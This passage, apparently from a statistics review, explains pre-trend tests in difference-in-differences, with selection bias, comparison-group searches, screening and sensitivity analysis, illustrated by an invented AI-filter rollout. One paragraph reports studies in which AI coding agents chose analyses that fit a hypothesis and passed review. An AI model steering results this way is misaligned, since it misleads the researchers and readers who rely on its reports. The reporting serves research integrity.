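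A pass reduced the bias in the estimated average effect in two studies, by 25% and 9%, and in the first-period estimate in three, by 29%, 16% and 9%. Roth gave every study a steady drift, so these exceptions must come from the pattern of errors. The coefficients in these studies evidently didn't have the equal variances and covariances that his proof requires. An evaluator with a real rollout can check this by calculating k from the estimated covariance matrix instead of relying on the general theorem.

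Roth also warns that the 12 studies may overstate the problem for research in general. If journals favour papers with no significant pre-trend, the published papers will tend to be those whose tests had little power.

### Why a pass doesn't undermine a sound comparison

The strongest defence of testing applies when trends really are parallel. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024), in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*, prove that in this case, given that the test passed, a 95% confidence interval still has at least a 95% chance of containing the true effect in large samples. The result holds for any correlation between the estimated effect and the pre-launch coefficients, and for several tests at once.

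The proof relies on a result about bell-shaped distributions, the Gaussian correlation inequality. Take two regions that are convex and symmetric about the centre of a normal distribution. The probability of landing in both is at least the product of the separate probabilities:

P(both) ≥ P(first region) × P(second region)

Let one region contain the samples whose intervals cover the true effect, and the other the samples that pass. Dividing both sides of the inequality by the probability of passing gives the theorem. For the filter with no drift, the probability that a sample falls in both regions is 0.909, slightly more than 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Dividing 0.909 by 0.95 gives the 95.7% coverage mentioned above.

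The conditions are easy to meet, since joint tests, simultaneous bands and individual two-sided tests are all convex and symmetric. The test doesn't need the right false-alarm rate. This matters because, in simulations based on the divorce data, Abadie and colleagues found that a nominal 5% test with clustered standard errors and a simultaneous band rejected about 15% of sound designs. A bootstrap version lowered this to 5%, but also reduced power from 50% to 31%. By the theorem, an overly strict test rejects more sound evaluations but doesn't make the intervals for the remaining ones too narrow.

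Hoshino and Nakano (2026), in *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences*, simulated 100,000 samples with parallel trends, no effect and a comparison group fixed in advance. Of these, 95,092 passed the pre-trend test, and the usual 5% test gave a false positive in 5.01% of those that passed. The guarantee doesn't extend to an evaluator who picks the comparison group that best fits the earlier months.

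The theorem also doesn't cover trends that are only roughly parallel. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* notes that the theorem assumes an exactly correct specification, so it doesn't immediately apply when an evaluator claims only that the violations are acceptably small. In real rollouts, that weaker claim is usually more believable. The filter table suggests that the practical loss is small when the drift is small. At a drift of 0.50 a month, the false-positive rate after a pass is 8%.

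### How harmful is a pass when trends diverge?

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille see less harm in Roth's simulations than he does. They count ten studies in which passing the pre-test increased the bias of the estimated average effect, but only two in which it did so by more than 20%. They conclude that pre-testing is rarely very harmful, even when trends differ. They add that the test still rejects such comparisons half the time, which helps if the evaluator then uses a less biased method.

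That reading depends on which effect the evaluator reports. For the first period, nine of the 12 studies had more than 20% extra bias. That result applies to a company that decides after one month whether to keep a filter, while a company that averages over a year is closer to the milder case. But with drift that the test detects half the time, the first-period false-positive rates in Roth's appendix rose after a pass in six studies, fell in five and stayed the same in one. No rise was larger than six percentage points. On either reading, the direct bias from drift is usually the larger problem.

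The April 2026 revision of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's paper, *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?*, adds results for comparisons that violate parallel trends. They identify conditions under which confidence intervals contain the true effect more often in samples that pass the pre-test than in all samples. This happens with the temporary spike in the filter example, where coverage rises from one half to two thirds.

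A pass also helps when the shocks are random. Suppose news events raise the number of abusive requests in some countries, and are as likely to hit wave 1 as wave 2. In his online appendix, Roth simulated the 12 studies with such shocks, large enough for the test to reject half the time. The false positive rate for the average effect ranged from 10% to 29% in all samples and from 4% to 23% after a pass, and it fell in every study. This fall follows from the correlation inequality. Because the shocks favour neither wave on average, the estimates are still centred on the true effect, but they are more spread out than the standard errors imply. A pass suggests that the shocks were probably small this time.

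Ferman (2019), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, reaches a similar conclusion for shocks that affect neighbouring places together. Testing the earlier periods doesn't worsen the excess of false positives, but the excess can still be severe after a pass, particularly when there are few earlier periods. An evaluator with one pre-launch coefficient and a country-by-country rollout has little protection against shocks or drift.

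Abadie and colleagues argue more broadly that testing can reduce the average bias of the results that pass, even if the diverging comparisons among them are more biased than diverging comparisons in general. This is because an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether trends diverge, and the test rejects diverging comparisons more often than parallel ones. They simulated studies of American divorce laws in which the laws had no effect, and gave half of the studies a steady drift that the test would detect half the time. Across 25,000 simulated data sets, the estimates that passed were less biased on average than the full set.

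This is compatible with Roth's theorem. His calculation holds the drift fixed and measures how conditioning on a pass changes the estimate, while theirs covers a mix of drifting and sound studies, which improves because the test removes a larger share of the drifting ones. How much a pass should reassure the company in the filter example depends on what it already knows. If it has good reason to think that wave 1 was already improving, a pass shouldn't reassure it much, and publishing only after a pass will exaggerate the result. If it doesn't know whether the waves differed, it can use the test to try to find out.

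### Changing the baseline to remove the correlation

Pre-test bias disappears if the effect estimate is uncorrelated with the coefficients in the test. Abadie and colleagues explain that the prediction method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess achieves this. In the simplest version, monthly errors are independent and have equal variance.

With one launch date and two pre-launch months, the method compares the month 1 gap with the average of the gaps in months −1 and 0. A high gap in either pre-launch month raises this baseline by the same amount, but it lowers the month −1 coefficient if it occurs in month 0 and raises it if it occurs in month −1. These opposite influences cancel, so neither the baseline nor the estimated effect is correlated with the test.

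If trends are parallel, the estimate has a standard error of 0.87 instead of 1, and its intervals have exactly 95% coverage after a pass. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille respond that other methods have at least 95% coverage in the same situation, so exact coverage is a smaller advantage than it may seem.

If the waves are drifting, the same baseline is worse. The average of the two earlier gaps is −1.02, and the expected month 1 gap is −3.96, so the expected estimate for the useless filter is

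−3.96 − (−1.02) = −2.94.

A pass leaves this figure unchanged, but the figure is further from the truth than the month 0 baseline's −2.36, which includes the pre-test bias. The false-positive rate is also higher, at 92% compared with 67%. A longer history makes the problem worse, because distant months are a poorer guide to where a drifting wave stood at launch. With four pre-launch months, the expected estimate is −4.90. In their divorce simulation, Abadie and colleagues found the same pattern. Screening helped the prediction method more than the conventional regression, but at short horizons the prediction estimates that passed were still mostly more biased than the regression estimates that passed.

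The −2.94 is also the average of the remainder in Roth's derivation, because subtracting half the month −1 coefficient from the month 1 coefficient is the same as using the average of both earlier months as the baseline. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* showed that this adjusted estimate is unbiased and more precise when pre-trends are parallel, whether or not the evaluator runs a test. The adjustment removes the error due to selection, but it can't remove the drift, and here it adds to the drift's effect.

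A temporary spike reverses the comparison. If wave 1's expected rate was 1.96 too high in month 0 and normal in month −1, averaging the two months halves the error from −1.96 to −0.98. So an evaluator needs to judge what could have gone wrong before choosing the baseline, even with an uncorrelated estimate.

### How the estimator changes the direction of the bias

Any estimate that uses the pre-launch months has its own correlation with the test, and the sign of that correlation determines which way a pass shifts the estimate. The table below compares four estimates for the drifting filter, whose true effect is zero. All four use the same test on the month −1 coefficient.

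| What the evaluator compares with the month 1 gap | Correlation with the test coefficient | Expected estimate, all samples | Expected estimate, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.50 | −1.96 | −2.36 |
| Average of months −1 and 0 | 0 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Month −1 | −0.50 | −3.92 | −3.52 |
| Month 0, with the earlier drift continued to month 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1.20 |

An evaluator might choose month −1 as the baseline if customers learned about the filter in month 0. Samples that pass tend to have a low gap in month −1, so this baseline makes the later fall look smaller. Reporting only after a pass therefore reduces the bias, but the bias with this baseline is much larger to begin with.

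The last row applies to evaluators who plan to correct for drift. Extending the earlier drift gives the right answer on average, because the waves were drifting steadily. But in the samples that pass the test, the drift looks too small, at 1.16 a month instead of 1.96. The evaluator therefore subtracts too little and credits a filter that has no effect with 1.20. The correction is right on average only if the evaluator reports the corrected estimate whether or not the sample passes.

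If the monthly errors are positively correlated in the way described above, the correlation between the test and the estimate based on the average of both earlier months changes from zero to negative, so a pass slightly reduces the error from a steady drift. This baseline therefore removes pre-test bias only under the assumptions about errors that make the two influences cancel.

### A simulation in which a pass lowers false positives

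These dependencies help interpret a result that seems to contradict Roth's. One of Ghose Chowdhury's simulations had no true effect and a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. The false-positive rate was 0.717 in all samples and 0.249 in those that passed the joint test. He stresses that 0.249 is still nearly five times the nominal 5% and attributes this to selection, since the samples that pass are those in which noise hides the drift. But selection of that kind should have raised the rate if the study used a month 0 baseline and equal variances.

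One possible explanation is the estimator, since the paper's main regression compares the average of all periods after launch with the average of all periods before it. If the two rates come from that regression, reporting only after a pass should leave the false-positive rate unchanged when errors are independent, and lower it somewhat when they are positively correlated. A fall of two thirds is much larger than that correlation would likely produce.

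Pooling rollouts of different sizes could produce such a fall. The paper varies the number of units in its study of the pre-trend test but gives no sample size for these two rates, so it is unclear whether they combine several sample sizes. To illustrate the effect of pooling, suppose half of all rollouts resemble the filter example, with a drift of 1 and a standard error of 1. The other half have the same drift but 25 times as many conversations, so their standard error is 0.2.

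| Rollouts | Samples that pass | False positives, all samples | False positives, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 83% | 17% | 20% |
| Larger | 0.1% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Both together | 42% | 58% | 20% |

Counting only the rollouts that pass raises the false-positive rate slightly at each size but lowers the combined rate from 58% to 20%. This happens because nearly all the larger rollouts fail the test, so those that pass are almost all small. In a small rollout, the same drift is less likely to look significant, both before and after launch. If Ghose Chowdhury's rates are pooled, their drop from 0.717 to 0.249 may reflect the same change in composition. In that case, someone evaluating a single rollout couldn't use the drop to judge how much a pass had reduced the risk of a false positive.

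Whatever the answer, he recommends reporting the estimate with a sensitivity analysis, whether the test passes or fails. Reporting every result eliminates pre-test bias, because no samples are left out, but the bias from the drift remains. For the useless filter with a month 0 baseline, the average estimate would then be −1.96 instead of −2.36.

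## When the test decides which comparison or which study is reported

An evaluator may look at several possible comparison groups and keep the one whose history most closely matches wave 1's. An organisation may run many evaluations and accept only those that pass the pre-trend test. Both practices use pre-launch data to choose which results readers see, and both can do more damage than testing a single comparison.

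### Picking the group that matches best

Suppose five groups of customers are still waiting for the filter. The evaluator picks the group whose earlier rates track wave 1's most closely, runs the pre-trend test on it, and reports the estimate if the group passes. Hoshino and Nakano simulated this procedure with no effect and parallel trends for all five groups. The usual 5% test of the effect gave a false positive in 20.87% of reported estimates, compared with 5.01% when the group was fixed in advance.

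The pre-trend test gives almost no protection here, because the best match nearly always passes. It passed in 98,359 of 100,000 samples, and requiring a pass lowered the false-positive rate only from 21.16% to 20.87%. The high rate comes from ranking the candidates. One of the five candidates passed its own pre-trend test in 95,092 samples and was the best match in 19,529 of those. Its false-positive rate was 20.78% when it was the best match and 0.93% when it was not.

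A close match before launch can go with a large error in the estimate. Suppose wave 1's rate sometimes swings up or down before launch because of school exams or shopping sales. One candidate group shares the exam swings and another shares the sales swings. After a large exam swing, the first group matches wave 1 well and the second doesn't, so the evaluator chooses the first. If the swing then fades faster in that group than in wave 1, the group's estimate is badly off. Upward and downward swings are equally likely, so the estimate is right on average, but its errors are largest when the evaluator chooses that group.

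Hoshino and Nakano give the condition for two candidates. Let a be the weight of a group's own earlier mismatch in the error of its estimate, and b the weight of its rival's mismatch, with everything measured in standard deviations. Then

variance of the reported error = 1 + (2/π)(b² − a²).

The usual test rejects too often when b is larger than a in absolute value, and too rarely when a is larger. With a = 0 and b = 0.9, the variance is 1.52 and a nominal 95% interval covers the true effect 90.6% of the time.

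The number of candidates matters less than how much they differ. With ten distinct candidates, the simulated false-positive rate was 35.57%. With five that depended on nearly the same shocks, it was 5.33%. If one group truly fits much better than the rest, chance has little effect on which one is selected, so the usual interval is close to correct in large samples.

The invented filter is of the milder kind if trends are parallel. When monthly errors are independent and month 0 is the baseline, each estimate depends on its own group's month −1 coefficient. Once that coefficient is known, the other groups' coefficients give no further information about the estimate. Choosing the group with the smallest coefficient therefore lowers the false positive rate to slightly below 5%.

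Drift in wave 1 is another matter. Suppose all the candidate groups are steady and wave 1 falls by 1.96 a month relative to each of them. If the company searches until it finds a group with a month −1 coefficient of zero, the expected estimate for the useless filter is

−1.96 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.96) = −2.94.

The event-study plot would be flat before launch and drop sharply after it. Switching comparison groups can't remove a drift that comes from wave 1 itself, but searching for a group that passes the pre-trend test can hide it.

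### Replaying the choice

Hoshino and Nakano's correction keeps the chosen group and its estimate and changes only the confidence interval. The evaluator works out which other estimates would have led to the same report:

1. Record the whole rule, including the candidates, the measure of fit, the pre-trend test, the order of the steps and how to break ties. Apply it and note the winner and its estimate.
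2. Estimate how all the groups' monthly averages vary together, and from that how far each average tends to move when the winner's estimate rises by one unit.
3. Let the estimate take other values, t, and move the averages accordingly: hypothetical averages = part unrelated to the estimate + t × movement per unit.
4. Apply the rule to each set of hypothetical averages, and keep the values of t for which the same group wins and passes.
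5. Restrict the estimate's normal distribution to those values. The 95% interval contains every effect for which the actual estimate falls outside the top and bottom 2.5% of the restricted distribution.

In the simulation with five candidates, the full correction, which replays both the ranking and the pre-trend test, lowered the false-positive rate to 5.06% on the same 98,359 reports. Replaying only the pre-trend test left it at 20.70%. When the true effect was two standard errors, the full correction detected it in 55% of reports.

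Hoshino and Nakano also returned to the Buenos Aires policing data. They compared the protected blocks with three overlapping pools of unprotected blocks. The largest contained all 839. The second left out those less than two blocks away from a protected one, leaving 678, and the third also left out those exactly two blocks away, leaving 452. The largest pool matched best and gave an estimate of 0.078 fewer car thefts per block each month.

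| How the evaluator chose the pool | 95% interval for the change in thefts |
|---|---|
| Largest pool, ignoring the choice | −0.124 to −0.031 |
| Largest pool, allowing for the ranking | −0.123 to 0.043 |
| Largest pool, allowing for the ranking and a pre-trend test | −0.139 to 0.043 |
| Farthest pool, fixed in advance | −0.128 to −0.033 |

The adjusted intervals include zero because the choice of pool was close. At an estimate only 0.76 standard errors higher, the largest and farthest pools would have tied. But this doesn't show that selection produced the original finding, since Di Tella and Schargrodsky used the farthest pool as their main reference. In simulations modelled on these data with no effect, the usual test gave false positives in only 3.46% of reports that passed. The adjusted intervals are wide because their guarantee holds for each possible choice of pool, not because the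 usual test rejects too often in this setting.

The effect of allowing for the choice of comparison varies greatly between studies. In data on American community health centres, the usual interval for the change in deaths per 100,000 older adults was −130 to −62. Allowing for the choice moved the upper limit to −50 under one measure of fit and left it almost unchanged under another. In a study of adults in Tennessee after cuts to public health insurance, the estimated rise in employment was 3.9 percentage points. One adjusted interval ran from 8 to 698 points, which excludes the estimate and includes impossible values. The estimate was less than 0.01 standard errors from a point where another comparison group would have been chosen. An evaluator who gets such an interval should report that the choice was almost a tie and show the results for the other group too.

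### Choosing outcomes, windows and waves

The same problem arises whenever results influence the analysis. Hoshino and Nakano find that testing five groups for pre-trends and reporting the passing group with the largest effect gives a false-positive rate of 21.97%, or 39.41% with ten groups. Replaying both the pre-trend test and the selection of the largest effect brings the rates back to about 5%. An evaluator who tries several outcomes or post-launch windows and reports the strongest result makes the same kind of choice.

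Adjusting for only part of a search can be worse than not adjusting at all. Hoshino and Nakano simulated a researcher who tried several measures of fit and kept the one with the largest effect. For one rarely reported combination of measure and group, the usual interval, which ignores the search, contained the true effect 94.7% of the time. An interval that allowed for the choice of group but not the choice of measure contained it only 76.7% of the time.

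Researchers can also search over matching variables. The synthetic control method compares a treated unit with a weighted mix of untreated units that resembles it before treatment. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020) found that researchers had substantial room to search over specifications when the number of pre-treatment periods was typical of published studies.

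Matching on earlier rates can also introduce bias even when the evaluator isn't searching for a favourable result. Suppose wave 1's rate is always 20, while other customers average 16 with temporary ups and downs. If the evaluator picks customers who happened to be at 20 before launch, their rate will fall back to 16 and a useless filter will appear to add 4 harmful replies. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) found that this error was larger with synthetic controls than with simpler matching. Matching on the earlier linear trend instead of the level didn't raise the false-positive rate in its simulations.

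If an evaluator drops the waves of a staggered rollout that have bad pre-trends, this changes which effect the study estimates, as Arora and Chand (2026) point out in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences*. If a filter prevents 6 harmful replies in wave 1 and 1 in wave 2, dropping wave 1 lowers the estimate from an average of 3.5 to 1, even if dropping it was justified.

Dropping waves can still be worthwhile. Arora and Chand reanalysed the American shale boom, where drilling appeared to raise house prices by about 7% in the pooled data. In the counties where drilling didn't begin during the housing run-up of the mid-2000s, they found essentially no effect. But choosing waves by their estimated pre-trends brings back pre-test bias, so they correct their interval for the choice and widen it to allow for trends that diverge later. They recommend also reporting the result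 for all waves.

### Departing from a registered plan

Registering an analysis in advance prevents these problems only while the evaluator keeps to it. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans*, treat an unplanned analysis as one that readers see only in some samples. They ask researchers to state the deviation set, which is every result that would have led the researchers to add that analysis. The researchers then calculate an interval with the right coverage within that set, using the same kind of restricted distribution as Hoshino and Nakano.

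Suppose a plan names replies about self-harm as the outcome, and the filter appears to prevent 2.6 of them with a standard error of 1. Because that result is significant, the evaluator also reports an unplanned estimate for violent threats, a reduction of 2.5 with the same standard error. The two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, so the part of the self-harm estimate unrelated to threats is 2.6 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.35. The self-harm result would have been significant only if

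1.35 + 0.5 × (estimate for threats) ≥ 1.96,

which requires an estimate for threats of at least 1.22. The usual interval for threats is 0.54 to 4.46. Allowing for the reason the evaluator looked, it is −0.70 to 4.45, so the evidence that the filter reduces threats is no longer significant. (A significant increase in self-harm would also have prompted the extra analysis, but it makes no practical difference to these numbers.)

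A failed pre-trend test is another common reason to depart from a plan. Suppose an evaluator planned to compare wave 1 with wave 2, found that wave 2 failed the test, and used wave 3 instead without testing it. If both waves have trends parallel to wave 1's and the monthly errors are independent and equally variable, the false-positive rate for the wave 3 estimate is about 8% in the samples where this switch happens. This is because the unusual months in wave 1 that caused the failure are also part of the new comparison.

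Some departures need no correction. Sarfati and Vilfort's examples are a new statistical method that the researcher would have used whatever the results, and a change prompted by a pilot on an independent sample. Correction is also unnecessary if the researcher makes the choice on one half of the data and estimates the effect on the other. If shocks hit whole countries, though, the halves have to contain different countries, because users from the same country would share the shock.

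Sarfati and Vilfort apply the method to an experiment on sleep among workers in Chennai. The researchers who ran the experiment had planned to report five treatment groups separately, but pooled some of them after seeing the results. The usual interval for the pooled effect of naps was 0.031 to 0.182. The method gives the same interval if the researchers pooled only because naps had similar effects with and without help sleeping at night. If they also required the night treatments to be statistically insignificant on their own, the interval becomes −0.0001 to 0.184. With a 10% significance threshold for that second requirement, the lower limit moves to −0.041.

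The correction therefore relies on an accurate account of why the researcher changed course. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful procedure can guarantee coverage if researchers may state any deviation set they like. They suggest using conventional thresholds, such as 5%, and showing how the interval changes under other thresholds. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that coverage should hold within the deviation set because people report or act on the unplanned estimate only in that case.

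AI agents make it easier to run many analyses and harder to account for how the reported one was chosen. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told coding agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to a hypothesis. One agent then reached supportive conclusions in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Reviewing the finished report may not catch this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs searched different sets of analyses, and many of their reports passed methodological review. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that filtering by an auditor reduced the effect of deliberate search but didn't eliminate it. It recommends disclosing the exact prompts. For a pre-trend test, the evaluator would also need to log every comparison group the agent tried.

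### Accepting only the evaluations that pass

Even if every evaluator fixes the comparison group in advance, an organisation selects results when it accepts only evaluations that pass. Roth models this choice for journals. A share θ of studies has the same difference in trends and the rest have parallel trends. His comparison of the two policies is

average bias with the rule / average bias without it = (confounded share of passing studies / θ) × (bias after a pass / bias in all samples).

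The first factor is usually below 1, because confounded studies fail more often. The second is often above 1 because of pre-test bias.

Among 100 rollouts like the invented one, the sound ones pass the test 95% of the time and give unbiased estimates. The confounded ones, with a drift of 1.96, pass half the time. Their estimates overstate the filter's benefit by an average of 1.96 across all samples and 2.36 in samples that pass.

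| | Half confounded | Nine in ten confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rollouts that pass | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Confounded rollouts that pass | 50 × 0.50 = 25 | 90 × 0.50 = 45 |
| Confounded share of passes | 25/72.5 = 34% | 45/54.5 = 83% |
| Average bias, all accepted | 0.50 × 1.96 = 0.98 | 0.90 × 1.96 = 1.76 |
| Average bias, only passes accepted | 0.345 × 2.36 = 0.81 | 0.826 × 2.36 = 1.95 |

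The rule helps in the first case and does harm in the second. To find the break-even share, set the two average biases equal:

θ × 0.50 × 2.36 / (0.95 − 0.45θ) = 1.96θ.

The expression in brackets is the overall pass rate. Dividing both sides by θ and solving for the pass rate gives 0.50 × 2.36/1.96 = 0.602, so θ = (0.95 − 0.602)/0.45, or about 77%. If fewer than 77% of rollouts are confounded, accepting only those that pass lowers the average bias.

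That threshold depends heavily on the size of the drift. The next table repeats the calculation for other drifts, again with half of the rollouts confounded.

| Drift per month | Average bias, all accepted | Average bias, only passes accepted | Share above which the rule raises bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Any share |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Any share |
| 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 77% |
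| 2.80 | 1.40 | 0.61 | 93% |

With a drift of 1 or less, the test rejects too few confounded rollouts to make up for the pre-test bias it adds. Roth likewise concludes that screening is ineffective when the test has little power or when few studies are credible before screening. If the confounding is instead a temporary spike in month 0, the bias is 1.56 among confounded rollouts that pass, down from 1.96 without the test, so the rule lowers average bias regardless of the share of rollouts that are confounded.

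Screening also discards sound work. Snyder and Zhuo (2018), in *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process*, studied nearly 30,000 published tests of this general kind, and their 2023 version, *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, lists pre-trend tests among them. For tests of whether randomised groups started out alike, they estimate that publication removes 46% of significant results, although only one in ten of those reflects a real fault. For other kinds of test, they estimate more faults and less removal. A company that randomly assigns groups to deployment waves is closer to the randomised case, so it would mostly be shelving sound evaluations whose groups differed by chance.

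### When a pass counts as clearance

Suppose a company keeps a filter whenever its evaluation passes the pre-trend test and shows a significant benefit. If all 100 filters are useless and half of the rollouts drift by 1.96 a month, the company keeps about 18 filters, compared with 26 if it ignored the pre-trend test. But 24% of the evaluations that pass the test still wrongly show a benefit, close to the 26% among all evaluations. If nine in ten rollouts drift, the test reduces the number of useless filters kept from 45 to 30, but the error rate is 55% among evaluations that pass, compared with 45% among all evaluations. Requiring a pass prevents some mistakes, but a pass is a poor reason to trust any particular result.

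Subtracting the average bias from each passing estimate wouldn't fix this. When half of the rollouts are confounded, that average is 0.81, but the expected bias is 2.36 for an evaluation of a confounded rollout and 0 for any other. The company has to judge whether its own rollout is confounded based on how it chose the waves.

The danger is greater when the company wants to show that a release does no harm, because an insignificant result then supports its case. Suppose a new model adds 1.96 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, and wave 1's rate was already falling by 1.96 a month. The drift cancels the harm, so the expected estimate is zero. Among samples that pass the pre-trend test, the expected estimate is −0.40, which would look like a slight improvement. Fewer than 1% of those samples would show a significant increase in harmful replies, compared with half of all samples if there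 were no drift.

A clearance rule also makes weak evaluations more likely to pass. Using a quarter of the conversations doubles the standard error, so a rollout with a drift of 1.96 original standard errors passes 83% of the time instead of 50%. Trying more comparison groups also raises the pass rate. If five steady groups are available and all the monthly errors are independent and equally variable, the chance that at least one passes is 5/6, or 83%. A company that makes release depend on the test should therefore choose the comparison group and set a minimum power beforehand, and require teams to submit every evaluation they run, including those that fail. It should treat the effect as unknown after a failure, because a useful filter can also fail the test.

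## Estimating the effect without assuming that trends were equal

An evaluator who doubts parallel trends can still learn about the effect. The evaluator can assume a limit on how far apart the waves would have moved after the launch date if the AI had not been deployed, or predict that gap from other data, and then work out which effects remain possible.

Suppose a rollout gives a month −1 coefficient of +0.9 and a month 1 coefficient of −3.0, each with a standard error of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Wave 1's rate therefore fell by 0.9 relative to wave 2's in the month before launch. This difference easily passes the usual pre-trend test, so an evaluator who relies on the test would report that the filter prevents 3.0 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, with a 95% interval for the coefficient from −4.96 to −1.04. But 0.9 is still the best estimate of the earlier drift,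 and accounting for it changes the conclusion considerably.

### Limiting the violation to a multiple of the earlier one

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed the best-known sensitivity analysis for this problem, a calculation of how the conclusion changes as larger violations of parallel trends are allowed. They offer two main ways to limit the violation. The relative-magnitude restriction, as Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, sets it out, is

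|difference in trends after launch| ≤ M × largest |difference in trends before launch|,

where each difference covers one month. The evaluator chooses M. Setting it to 0 gives parallel trends, and setting it to 1 allows a violation as large as the worst one before launch. The rollout above has only one earlier difference, 0.9, so with M = 1 the effect lies between −3.0 − 0.9 = −3.9 and −3.0 + 0.9 = −2.1.

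The breakdown value is the smallest M at which the conclusion fails, which here means that the range includes zero. That value is 3.0/0.9, or about 3.3. The waves would have had to move apart more than three times as fast after launch as before it to produce the whole estimate, which sounds reassuring.

Sampling error makes it much less so. The range treats 0.9 as the true drift, but with a standard error of 1, the data are compatible with an earlier drift of almost 2.9 a month. One cautious remedy is to calculate a 95% interval for each end of the range, then report everything from the lowest limit to the highest. Leavitt uses a version of this approach, while Rambachan and Roth have more elaborate procedures that can give different limits. For the rollout above, the cautious version gives:

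| M | Range before sampling error | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −4.96 to −1.04 |
| 0.5 | −3.45 to −2.55 | −5.15 to 0.04 |
| 1 | −3.9 to −2.1 | −5.9 to 1.3 |
| 2 | −4.8 to −1.2 | −8.2 to 4.0 |

The breakdown value falls from 3.3 to 0.48, so the evidence for a benefit holds only if the violation after launch was less than about half as large as the one before. An evaluator who quotes a breakdown value should say whether it allows for sampling error.

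The violations add up over time. If the gap between the waves can grow by 0.9 each month, the possible error is 0.9 in month 1, 1.8 in month 2 and 2.7 in month 3, so the estimated average effect over the three months could be off by 1.8.

The reasonable value of M depends on why the waves diverged. Fenaroli's *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* gives a model in which M = 1 is safe. In that model's version of the filter, the company chooses customers with high rates in month −1 and launches in month 1, and a fixed share of each customer's bad luck carries over from month to month. If that share is one half and wave 1 is 4 above wave 2 in month −1, the gap shrinks to 2 in month 0 and would have shrunk to 1 in month 1 without the launch. The violation is therefore 2 before launch and 1 after, so M = 0.5 would be enough.

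The same kind of selection can make the method fail if the company bases its choice on different months. In the earlier example, where customers received a useless filter after two months of bad luck, the waves moved in parallel before launch and the estimate was still wrong by 4. Because the violation before launch was zero, any multiple of it is also zero, and the relative-magnitude range would be exactly −4 for any M. The method uses earlier violations to set limits on later ones, so it cannot detect a violation that first appears at launch.

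### Continuing the trend

Rambachan and Roth's other restriction limits how sharply the drift can change. If L is the largest change that the evaluator will allow from one month to the next, the smoothness restriction is

|difference in trends after launch − difference in trends before launch| ≤ L.

With L = 0, the drift continues exactly as before. Wave 1 would have fallen by another 0.9 in month 1 without the filter, so the estimated effect is

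−3.0 + 0.9 = −2.1.

This estimate adds the two coefficients, so its variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and its standard error is 1.73. The 95% interval runs from about −5.5 to 1.3. Allowing for the drift removes less than a third of the estimated benefit, but the larger standard error is enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

Before sampling error, the range is −2.1 ± L, so it reaches zero at L = 2.1, the breakdown value. For the true effect to be zero, the drift would have to have accelerated from 0.9 to 3.0 a month. The allowance is L in month 1, 3L in month 2 and 6L in month 3, because each month's drift can differ from the last by up to L.

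The two restrictions suit different causes of divergence between the waves. If news events push the waves apart in irregular bursts, we have no reason to expect the last burst to continue, so a multiple of past violations is the more natural limit. If administrators in wave 1 are steadily improving their instructions, the drift has a direction, which a range centred on −3.0 does not account for.

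An evaluator can also commit to one projected path and report a single estimate. In *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, Anteneh starts with a flat gap between the groups, then tries a straight line, a quadratic curve, and so on, stopping at the first shape that the pre-launch data do not reject. The procedure then extends that shape past launch. Anteneh proves that the evaluator can still average the effects when different waves need different shapes.

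Anteneh applies this to the American Medicaid expansion. Insurance coverage was already diverging between the states that expanded the programme and those that did not, and a joint pre-trend test clearly rejected a constant gap. The projected trends imply that expansion raised coverage by about six percentage points, an estimate that someone who stopped after the failed test would not have had.

Extra flexibility is expensive when the history is short. If the monthly errors are independent, as in the filter example, and the evaluator uses only as many pre-launch months as the curve requires, the standard errors for month 1 are:

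| Shape of the gap without the filter | Pre-launch months used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1.00 |
| Straight line | 2 | 1.73 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 3.16 |

More pre-launch data helps a lot if the assumed shape of the trend is correct. Fitting a straight line to six pre-launch months would give a standard error of 0.97 instead of 1.73.

Choosing the shape with a test brings back the problem of low power. With an estimated drift of 0.9 and a standard error of 1, the test does not reject a flat gap, so Anteneh's procedure would keep it and report the conventional −3.0. In Anteneh's simulations, the intervals' coverage stayed close to the intended level after this selection step, but that result depends on how large the simulated trends were relative to the noise.

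Extending the pre-launch trend past launch is always a guess. Administrators may fix the worst instructions first, so that each later month brings a smaller improvement. Subtracting a straight-line trend would then remove too much and make the filter look less useful than it is. A steady decline would also eventually take harmful replies below zero, which is impossible.

### A test that the assumption requires

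The relative-magnitude restriction applies however large the earlier violations were, but it may be hard to believe when they were large. If two waves moved apart by 0.9 in the month before launch, it may be reasonable to expect them to move apart by no more than 0.9 in the month after. If they moved apart by 9, the evaluator might conclude that wave 2 is a poor comparison for wave 1.

In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw build this judgement into the assumption described earlier, which they call conditional extrapolation:

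if severity before launch ≤ threshold, then severity after launch ≤ severity before launch.

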